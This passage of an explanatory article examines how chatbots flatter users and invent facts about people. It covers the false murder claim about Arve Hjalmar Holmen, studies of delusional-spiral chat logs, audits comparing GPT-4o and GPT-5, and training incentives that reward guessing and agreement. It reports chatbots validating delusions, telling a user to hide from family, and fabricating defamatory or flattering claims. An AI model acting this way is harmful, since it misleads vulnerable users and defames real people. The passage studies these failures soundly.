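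Cover letters are just as positive. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, collected 5,500 letters by eleven models for both strong and moderately suitable candidates. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, every model's letters averaged about 0.996. The scale adds up positive and negative words, so almost any long, upbeat letter will score close to 1. It doesn't measure accuracy, and a glowing letter may contain no inventions. But employers can't learn much about an applicant from a tone that hardly varies.

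### A false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that he was the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who had died in a pond near their home in December 2020. It said a court had convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder his third son, and had sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

None of this happened, and Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. But he does have three sons, his hometown is Trondheim, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was about right. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says that some people "think that there is no smoke without fire".

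The Vienna-based privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. The group argues that OpenAI violated the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. It wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust its model, temporarily restrict its use of his data, and pay a fine.

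How ChatGPT arrived at the story is unclear. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, noyb found no murder case connected to Holmen's name in newspaper archives and said ChatGPT's memory feature was off. But Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, and those messages, which noyb didn't release, could have supplied some of the accurate details. noyb released only a screenshot of the answer. It said other accounts could also produce the story but shared no evidence, and The Decoder couldn't reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

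OpenAI says the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, although noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system, as Dawn (2025), a Pakistani newspaper, reported. Noyb's claim is hard to verify, because failing to get the story again doesn't prove that the model can't generate it.

noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it, and its log had no entries since June 2025. In the complaint, noyb argued that Norway's regulator could handle the matter itself because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over ChatGPT, but by June 30, 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy, which noyb filed in Austria in 2024, is also pending, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*.

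Lawyers also disagree about whether an invented statement counts as personal data at all. According to Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, it depends on whether the statement appears to be fact or fiction. ChatGPT presented its answer about Holmen as fact.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two similar cases. ChatGPT accused a professor of making sexual comments to a student and cited an article that didn't exist. It also said that a mayor had gone to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. Microsoft's Copilot portrayed Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. The chatbots linked the mayor and Bernklau to real crime stories but gave them the wrong roles.

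### Why errors are more common for little-known people

*FActScore* (2023) introduced a widely used way to count errors in biographies. The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. Human annotators split each biography into small factual claims, such as a birthplace or a job, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is:

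factual precision = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the biography

A biography in which 15 of 20 claims are supported scores 75%. An invented prize lowers the score as much as an invented arrest, so the score can show how often a model is wrong about people but not whether the errors flatter them.

Models are much less accurate about obscure people. On *ADAM*, a set of questions about people's lives, GPT-4 was about 65% accurate for little-known people and over 90% for very famous ones, according to *ADAM* (2025). *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) shows how the kind of error changes as well. The researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and grouped the subjects of their questions by Wikipedia views:

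| Type of answer | Least-viewed subjects | Most-viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, but based on a real association with the subject | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong and unconnected to the subject | 94% | 34% |

If a chatbot says a politician was born in the city they governed, when they grew up in another, the error is based on a real association. The mistakes about Bernklau and the mayor are similar. When a person is unknown, the model has few associations to confuse, so it mostly produces details unconnected to that person.

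A model may not have learned every fact about a famous person. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models have often learned a famous bridge's name but not its opening year, because most texts that mention the bridge leave out the year. Each fact has to appear often enough on its own to be learned. The study covered places and institutions rather than people, but a model can probably also learn an actor's name without learning which secondary school the actor attended.

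Today's models are very good at recalling basic facts about public figures. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models recalled gender and age correctly more than 97% of the time. They also reliably treated slightly altered names as the famous person's name. This helps with typos, but a model could confuse someone whose real name is one letter away from a celebrity's with that celebrity, and the mistake could be flattering or unflattering.

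Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess when they lack information because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A request for a whole biography adds to the problem because it calls for many facts at once. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that larger models put more facts into their biographies, and that models resorted to inventing them when they had to write about people they had little information on.

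Searching for information helps a lot, raising most of the leading models' scores on ADAM above 95%. But Holmen wasn't a public figure, and a search for a private person may find nothing or someone else with the same name.

### What shapes an invented life

When a model has no facts about a person, it has to rely on what usually appears in that kind of text. Someone who asks "Who is this person?" implies that the person is worth describing. Most people with published biographies did something notable, and many private citizens in the news are there because of an accident or a crime. This may be why a model can falsely describe a stranger as an award winner or a murderer. The explanation is only plausible, since nobody has traced how ChatGPT produced the story about Holmen.

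There is better evidence that small cues change how impressive an invented career is. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had a model write CVs for fictional academics at Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less prestigious public universities nearby. Measures such as productivity and impact differed greatly with the university's prestige, in some respects more than they do in real careers. The academics were fictional, so none of the CVs was true or false about anyone, but a real researcher at a less prestigious university could receive an invented record that undersells them.

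Invented scholarly references also tend to favor people who already have status. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025, and finds that they disproportionately credited prominent and male scholars. An invented paper adds to a famous professor's apparent output even if the user didn't mean to flatter anyone. The model may name that professor simply because the name appears often in its training data.

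### The smartest baby of 1996

Eddy Burback's case is different because he supplied the flattering claim himself. For a YouTube video in 2025, he told ChatGPT that he had been the smartest baby in the world in 1996, and that he had created masterpieces and solved complex equations before his first birthday. According to *ChatGPT Plays Along With YouTuber’s Delusions, Things Turn Dark Fast* (Miller, 2025), ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically within two messages.

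Nobody ranked the world's babies by intelligence in 1996, so ChatGPT had no basis for agreeing. It then built on the claim as if it were established. It encouraged Burback to leave his family and keep his whereabouts from his twin brother, recommended a diet of baby food, and told him to worship a rock. Boing Boing adds that ChatGPT encouraged him to use radio towers to amplify his brainwaves.

Burback made increasingly absurd claims to ChatGPT to see whether it would object, and followed its advice on camera. The video is good evidence that ChatGPT would accept an obviously false claim and elaborate on it at length. It can't show how often this happens to people who aren't trying to cause it, or whether ChatGPT would have called Burback a genius if he hadn't suggested it.

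The response depends on the model as well as the user's framing, since one model may reject a premise that another accepts. When OpenAI briefly moved users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the newer model suggested psychological services, but Burback could switch back to GPT-4o.

### How to measure which way the errors lean

In these cases, models tend to praise people when the task calls for it, and they often elaborate on a flattering claim that the user supplies. When asked a neutral question about an unknown person, they can also invent deeply damaging claims. None of the studies shows whether models lean toward flattery independently of the task.

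The well-known cases can't settle this either, because the stories that reach the public are unusual. Someone whom ChatGPT calls a murderer has a strong reason to complain to a regulator, while someone whom it credits with an extra degree might not notice or might be pleased. But people also share compliments from chatbots online because they find them exciting or funny.

A fair test would start with a random sample of real people who agreed to take part, including many with ordinary careers, and a verified record of each person's life. The researchers would give several models the same limited information about each person and request different kinds of text. Reviewers who didn't know which request had produced a statement would then label every false one as flattering, neutral or damaging. A simple measure of direction would be:

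lean = (flattering errors − damaging errors) ÷ all errors

Suppose the results for 100 errors of each kind looked like this:

| Request | Flattering | Neutral | Damaging | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reference letter | 70 | 25 | 5 | +65% |
| Write a letter of complaint about this person | 5 | 25 | 70 | −65% |
| Who is this person? | 40 | 40 | 20 | +20% |

In this hypothetical example, the model invents faults for a complaint as readily as it invents strengths for a reference, so those errors reflect the request. The 20% lean in answers to the neutral question would be better evidence of a general tendency to flatter. If the model invented strengths for the reference but refused to invent faults for the complaint, that would also suggest flattery, or at least caution about accusing people.

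The researchers should vary whether the user appears to be the person described or someone else, as in a test of IQ estimates, to see how much of the bias toward flattery comes from pleasing the user. They should also count real achievements that the model left out and replies stating that it had no information.

Severity needs a separate measure. A model that gave 99 people a slightly better job title and falsely called one a murderer would have a lean of +98%, which would hide its most serious error.

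## How often it happens in the chat logs of 19 harmed users

Measuring how often chatbots make inflated claims about their users requires complete chat histories, not just published cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Nineteen people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or their families, had shared the conversations.

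The researchers found participants through a survey and the Human Line Project, a nonprofit community for people harmed by chatbots. Allan Brooks helped connect them with participants. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories. One came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. Another participant died by suicide while messaging with a chatbot.

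### What the researchers counted

Moore and colleagues wrote 28 codes, which are labels for particular kinds of message, each with a definition and examples. They had a Gemini model read every message along with the three before it and score from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each code. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match, but some required a 9.

Three of the codes resemble the claims in the earlier cases. "Grand significance" covers messages that attribute historical, cosmic or spiritual importance to the user or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that their idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

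Another code covers claims that other people admire the user or will in future. For example, a chatbot predicted that a user would be "eventually trusted" and "then probably heavily recruited".

The code for misrepresented abilities covers claims to powers or limits that the chatbot doesn't have, and promises it can't keep, such as a promise to keep information private. One chatbot wrote, "I feel your feet on the Earth." ChatGPT's promise to report Brooks's conversation to OpenAI would fit this code too. The code excludes claims too vague to have a practical meaning, such as one chatbot's statement that it had received a user's "entire core download".

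None of the 28 codes is specifically for invented numbers. If a chatbot told someone they were in the top 1% of thinkers, the message would probably count as positive affirmation, the code for praise and encouragement. It might also count as grand significance if the chatbot added that the person would change history. The totals therefore don't separate praise that includes an invented number from other praise.

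### The rates

| Code | Messages flagged by Gemini | Average share of chatbot messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | 134,628 | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Grand significance | 75,450 | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented abilities | 83,342 | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Claims to be sentient | 50,613 | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Others admire the user | 10,390 | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |

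The percentages are averages of the participants' individual rates, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as the one with 121,415, who supplied 31% of the collection. Pooling all the messages would give somewhat different results. For example, if chatbots wrote about half of the messages, Gemini flagged about 43% of all chatbot messages for misrepresented abilities.

Every participant had at least five messages flagged for grand significance and at least five for misrepresented abilities. Fifteen of the 19 had at least five about other people's admiration.

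Moore and colleagues give two figures for the share of chatbot messages with at least one sycophancy code. They report more than 80% in their introduction, but more than 70% in the caption of the chart they cite for that figure and on the study's web page.

The table of individual codes can't be used to tell which figure is right, because it has no total for sycophancy and one message can match several codes. Part of the gap could arise because the researchers' text counts a chatbot's claim to a unique connection with the user as sycophancy, while their table lists it under relationships. But Gemini flagged only 7.7% of messages for this, so moving the code would change the total by at most 7.7 points. "More than 70%" is the safer figure because it is true in either case.

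Even that figure covers more than undeserved praise. The sycophancy codes include encouragement such as "You're on the right track", whether or not it was true, and messages that simply summarize what the user has said.

### How accurate Gemini's labels were

To check Gemini's labels, the researchers sampled 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. Three of the researchers labeled each message without seeing Gemini's label. Gemini's label was the same as the human majority's on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%.

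Some of that agreement would occur by chance. The human majority said yes to 34% of the messages and Gemini said yes to 53%, so they would have agreed on about 49% even if their answers were unrelated. A statistic called Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

Kappa here was 0.566, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

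Gemini's mistakes were mostly false alarms. It flagged 116 messages that the human majority rejected and missed eight that the majority accepted. It did especially badly on the three codes closest to the earlier cases. The majority confirmed 4 of the 13 messages Gemini flagged for grand significance, 5 of the 14 for misrepresented abilities, and neither of the two for other people's admiration.

If the checked messages are typical, the true rate is closer to 12% than 37.5% for grand significance and about 13% for misrepresented abilities. These corrections are very rough because so few messages were checked, and either rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

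The human labels are also imperfect. The three raters never all agreed that a message showed grand significance. Two of them didn't count "I feel your feet on the Earth" as a misrepresented ability, although the researchers later decided that it probably should have counted. The researchers recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to check.

### The link with longer conversations

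Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages tended to come before long stretches of further conversation. For each code, they fitted this equation:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

The important number is β₁. If it were 0.69, about twice as many messages would follow a message with the code as would follow one without it at the same relative point, because e^0.69 is about 2.

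Messages expressing romantic interest had the strongest link to longer conversations, with more than twice as much conversation after them. Grand significance and misrepresented abilities were also among the seven codes with the strongest links.

This doesn't show that flattery or false claims kept people talking. Suppose someone has one 2,000-message conversation about a new theory of physics and several ten-message conversations about recipes. The chatbot is much more likely to mention historic discoveries in the physics conversation, which has 1,000 messages left at its halfway point, compared with five in a recipe conversation. The equation would therefore link grand claims with longer conversations even if the person kept going only because they liked physics.

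Longer conversations could also lead chatbots to make more extravagant claims. The equation accounts for a message's position in the conversation, but not for the topic or the user's enthusiasm. An experiment could test for cause by randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or don't make such claims.

### Who the results apply to

All 19 participants had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The remaining logs will therefore contain more grand claims than ordinary chat logs do, but the study can't show how many more because it had no comparison group. Logs from equally heavy users who weren't harmed could serve as one.

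The results also come mostly from one model, GPT-4o. Among messages where the researchers could identify the model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5. OpenAI has released several models since then.

Four of the researchers write in a Stanford policy summary, *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, that chatbots "readily make grandiose claims about users". The logs contain many examples, but they can't show how readily chatbots do this with people in general.

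In Stanford's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026), Jared Moore describes chatbots "dismissing counterevidence" and says this can destabilize someone prone to delusions. Gemini flagged only 2.7% of chatbot messages for it, but one such message could matter more than many compliments if it came just as the user was about to give up a false belief.

### Newspaper analyses of shared chats

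Two newspapers examined much larger collections of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating share links. The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 from the Internet Archive and analyzed the 47,000 that were mainly in English, according to reading notes titled *chatgpt usage*. They dated from June 2024 to August 2025, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025).

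ChatGPT began its replies with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as it began with "no" or "wrong". These counts don't show how often it was wrong to agree, because "yes" is sometimes the right answer, as when someone asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Measuring sycophancy would require finding the messages in which users were mistaken and counting how often ChatGPT agreed with them.

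The Post reported in *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (2025) that people discussed abstract subjects, such as the nature of reality or their ideas for breakthrough medical treatments, in more than one in ten of the chats. Brooks's conversation was of this kind. The share is an upper limit on how many of the chats could resemble his in subject, and most of those chats may have contained no flattery.

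The Wall Street Journal collected 96,000 transcripts from May 2023 to August 2025, according to Slashdot. Its reporters reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with signs of delusion. Landymore describes ChatGPT confirming users' delusions and adding new ones.

"Dozens" is hard to turn into a rate. If the reporters found 40, that would be 0.04% of all the transcripts but up to 40% of the long ones they reviewed. The 0.04% is probably too low, because there may be more in the transcripts they didn't review, and the 40% is probably too high for ordinary chats, because the reporters chose unusually long ones.

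*The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Journal's entry for an Online Journalism Award, states that the risk of delusion grew the longer people talked to a chatbot. This is plausible, but to establish it, the reporters would need to know how often signs of delusion appeared in short transcripts as well as long ones.

These collections are less selective than the logs of 19 harmed users, but they aren't random samples of ChatGPT use, since people chose which chats to share. The Post gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the 500 chats that people sorted by topic. That margin accounts for sampling error in drawing 500 chats from the collection, but not for differences between shared and private chats.

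### A much larger sample from Claude

Companies can study private conversations without waiting for users to share them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The examples included replies that validated grandiose spiritual identities with words such as "CONFIRMED".

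Sharma and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that extreme cases make up a small share of ordinary use, at least for Claude. They don't conflict with the high rates in the 19 users' logs, because Moore and colleagues counted individual messages from people who had been harmed, while Sharma and colleagues counted severe cases among conversations from a general population of users.

It also doesn't give a rate for flattering inventions. The category includes other false beliefs, such as stories of persecution, and a casual remark that someone is in the top 1% would probably not count as severe. The researchers measured the potential for distortion, since a transcript often doesn't show what the user ended up believing.

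They also found that moderate or severe problems of this general kind became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had submitted feedback on. The cause is unclear, but different kinds of people may have begun submitting feedback.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the same simulated user

Real chat logs can't show whether one model flatters more than another if the models have different users. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reduced this problem by having another AI model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user. Kimi K2 held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, starting from the same 14 opening messages, which involved conspiracy theories, signs of mania and amateur science.

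The researchers tested both models in the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that other software uses to reach a model. That made 56 conversations in all. Two research assistants graded every reply and gave each instance of a behavior a strength from 1 to 3. These are the average totals per turn:

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
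| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |

On the website, GPT-5 scored 53% lower than GPT-4o for sycophancy and 70% lower for reinforcing delusions. Later models may therefore have lower rates than those in the 19 users' logs, even among similar users.

The scores count instances of praise and weight them by severity, so they aren't percentages of replies. One reply with two moderate instances would score 4, the same as four replies with one mild instance each. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's score of 0.78 as an average of nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn, but it could also come from one moderate instance every two or three turns.

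The graders also often disagreed about what counted as sycophancy. Their sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.68 for their scores on referrals to outside help. The big difference between the models is more reliable than the exact scores, since it appeared whichever grader the researchers used.

GPT-4o reinforced delusions almost twice as much through the API as on the website. OpenAI may have given the two versions different instructions or safety filters. Researchers usually test models through the API because it is easier to automate, so their results may not match what website users see.

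Results can also change over time, even for a model with the same name. In API tests in August 2025, GPT-5 scored about ten times higher for harmful behaviors than for helpful ones such as pushing back. By October, it scored far higher for the helpful ones.

The researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept earlier conversations from affecting later ones. The audit therefore doesn't show whether stored memories make flattery more common.

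### Invented facts, but no count of invented ranks

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) come closest to counting what chatbots invent about users. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked them to do six tasks, including writing a dating profile, a letter of recommendation and a description of the person's apartment. Another model then sorted 143,616 claims by whether the three facts supported them.

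On average, 31.1% of a model's claims had no basis in the facts, and another 10.5% relied on stereotypes. A claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the rest of the person's fictional profile. Together, the two kinds made up 35% to 49% of each model's claims.

The tasks made invention likely, because a person's job and two hobbies aren't enough information to describe their apartment. The combined rate was 59% for the most imaginative tasks and 27% for the most concrete ones, such as choosing a gift. It would presumably be even lower when users want help with a spreadsheet. Sun and colleagues also didn't record whether the inventions were flattering.

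Asking the models to classify their own claims wouldn't have given the right rate either. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, classified 13% of its claims as unsupported or stereotyped, while the independent judge classified 48.7% of them that way.

No published study appears to count how often chatbots invent percentiles or ranks for their users. This should be easier to measure than grand significance, because researchers could search a random sample of conversations for phrases such as "top 1%", "percentile" and "one in a million", and check whether the context or a published source supported each figure. They could start with the public transcripts that the newspapers used, although the result would apply only to shared chats.

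They would also need to report the rate per user as well as per reply, because the two can be very different. If the chance of an invented rank is the same for every reply and the replies are independent:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − chance per reply)^(number of replies)

If a chatbot invented a rank in one reply out of 10,000, someone who receives 1,300 replies a year would have about a 12% chance of seeing at least one invented rank in that time. But the risk would be concentrated among people who ask how they compare with others, so the researchers should also report how often asking directly produces an invented rank.

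## Why praise and invention occur together

A chatbot that tells someone "you're in the top 1% of users" is both complimenting them and inventing a figure. Developers don't intend this, and it probably results from several stages of training and use, each of which makes it a little more likely. The evidence is better for some stages than for others, and no published experiment appears to have tracked how such a claim develops across all of them.

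### Why "top 1%" is a likely continuation

A language model first learns to predict text. Suppose its reply so far reads "Compared with other users, you are in the top". In ordinary writing, a number nearly always comes next, so the model gives numbers a high probability. People presumably also write about the top 1% or 5% far more often than the top 43%, because few people announce a middling rank. The model may therefore lean toward a flattering figure even before anyone rates its replies.

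The September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues explains why the number will usually be wrong. It compares writing an answer with a simpler task, judging whether a given answer is valid, using a half-and-half mix of valid and wrong answers. For a model that has only learned to predict text, they prove that, roughly:

rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 × rate of mistakes in judging validity

Suppose a user's true rank is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the model has no information about it. It can't tell the right rank from a wrong one, so it misjudges about half of the mix. The full formula doubles that rate, giving about 100%, and subtracts small corrections. A model that chose evenly among the 100 ranks would be wrong 99% of the time.

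The same theory predicts errors even on facts that, unlike a private user's rank, do appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

A model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues count as a valid answer. But a model that imitates text will write this only about as often as people do in similar passages. People rarely begin a sentence about someone's rank unless they have a rank in mind.

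### Why guessing pays

Later training is supposed to correct such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers changes that. If p is the chance that a guess is right and L is the penalty:

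average score for guessing = p − (1 − p) × L

Guessing beats "I don't know" only if p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Average score, 1% chance of being right | Average score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.01 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.98 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.96 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.90 | −1.00 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

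Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

OpenAI's summary of the research, also by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it was wrong almost three times as often. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4, both below the zero a model would get for never answering.

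The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much these tests contribute to a chatbot inventing a user's rank. The tests influence which versions of a model developers keep, and they consist mostly of exam-style questions with known answers. A habit of guessing dates may carry over to guessing how a user compares with strangers, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test for that.

### What people reward

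Suppose raters compare two replies during preference training. One says the user is in the top 1%, and the other says the chatbot can't compare users. If raters choose the first because it is pleasant, training rewards the invented figure along with the praise. Raters judge the whole reply and usually can't check the number.

It isn't clear that raters choose this way. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices. They used a Gemini model to grade how much each reply validated the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

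| Collection | Preferred reply was more validating | Less validating | Share more validating, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers comparing models) | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for validation is modest, and much of it is harmless, because the gap was often largest when the user was right and the model should have agreed.

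When the user was wrong, the results differed between collections. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more validating reply was ahead by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and behind by 2.3 in Community Alignment. The category closest to "top 1%" is unsupported claims about oneself. Only Community Alignment had more than 100 examples of these, and the more validating reply was behind by 7.7 points there. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of flattery, that raters just like hearing it.

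People may judge praise differently when it is about them, though. An annotator has less reason to enjoy the praise than the person it describes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on these choices, so their analysis can't show how strongly a small preference affects the finished model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's short-lived April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of such signals going wrong. When one Reddit user pitched ChatGPT a business selling literal "shit on a stick", it called the idea genius and encouraged the user to invest $30,000.

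OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

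The update's scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. It made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. But the episode does show that a model can do well with users and on standard tests while becoming much too flattering.

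### Graders that reward agreement

Developers also use models to grade replies during training, and those graders need instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant instructions could reward sycophancy. They had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

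They then trained a small Meta model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each set of rules, and again with rules favoring the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposite versions. The gap was a third of a percentage point at step 10 and kept growing. In all 20 pairs, the model trained toward the value agreed inappropriately more often than its opposite.

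Only the grading rules differed within each pair, so the experiment shows that such rules can teach a model to agree too much. It doesn't show how often companies' real rules do so, because the researchers selected these 20 values as the ones most likely to produce the effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

A grader told to reward supportiveness might well prefer "you're in the top 1%" to "I have no way of knowing". Its instructions would give it no reason to penalize the number unless they also required evidence for figures.

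### How one claim leads to the next

Once a chatbot has written "top 1%", the phrase is part of the context for its later replies. If the user asks what makes them so rare, the most natural continuation is a list of reasons. If they ask how many people are like them, the model can take 1% of 1.2 billion users and answer 12 million. The arithmetic is correct, which can make the invented rank look better supported. Kalai and colleagues mention this "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination that other researchers have proposed.

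Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how stored information about a user affects chatbots' agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw out unjustified agreement, each suited to a particular fictional person, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average.

Adding somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone wasn't the cause. A long technical conversation slightly lowered the rate. Earlier conversation that revealed a fictional person's character raised it by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it was about a different person.

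The profile had less effect when it was further from the message. It added only 3.9 points when about 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of technical conversation separated the two.

These results are causal because each model received the same message under every condition. However, the experiment used ordinary profiles and didn't test saved notes of a chatbot's own earlier praise, such as a note that the user is in the top 1% of thinkers. Such a note would appear in the context much as a profile does, and it might have a bigger effect because it directly supports the next compliment.

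### Do flattery and falsehood rise together?

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that praise and invention occur together. Keough, an independent researcher, sent 350 provocative prompts to eight versions of Gemini from three generations and collected 8,830 replies. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and for untruthfulness. It was one of the eight versions tested, so it also graded its own replies.

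The prompts in which users demanded praise for their mind or abilities drew the most sycophancy, with an average score of 3.27 without special instructions. In one, the user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and wanted to hear that it was a breakthrough. Gemini called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

The correlation between the two scores rose from 0.30 in the Gemini 2.0 generation to 0.41 in 2.5 and 0.50 in 3.0, which means the scores moved together more closely in each generation. Average sycophancy without special instructions rose from 1.90 to 2.64, then fell to 2.01, so the models did not become steadily more flattering.

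This correlation is weak evidence of a real link. The same judge gave both scores in a single pass, so a bad impression of one could have affected the other, and nobody checked the replies against reference answers. The scales also overlap. A reply could get the worst truthfulness score for agreeing with a user's error, which is also a form of sycophancy, so some correlation was built in. And 94% of replies got the best truthfulness score, so the whole pattern came from the other 6%.

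Keough also compared the judge with five human raters, who included Keough and three of Keough's relatives. The raters' sycophancy scores had a correlation of just 0.23 with the judge's. The audit is useful as a collection of examples and a comparison of prompts, but it doesn't show that flattery causes false claims.

A medical experiment gives clearer evidence that pressure from a user can produce false answers. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026), chatbots diagnosed the same dental cases with a neutral prompt, a misleading cue and an authoritative cue:

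| Chatbot | Correct, neutral prompt | Correct, misleading cue | Correct, authoritative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |

The cases were the same, so the cues probably caused the drop. But making up a percentile differs from giving in to a wrong diagnosis, because the chatbot has to supply the falsehood itself.

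### Training models to be warm

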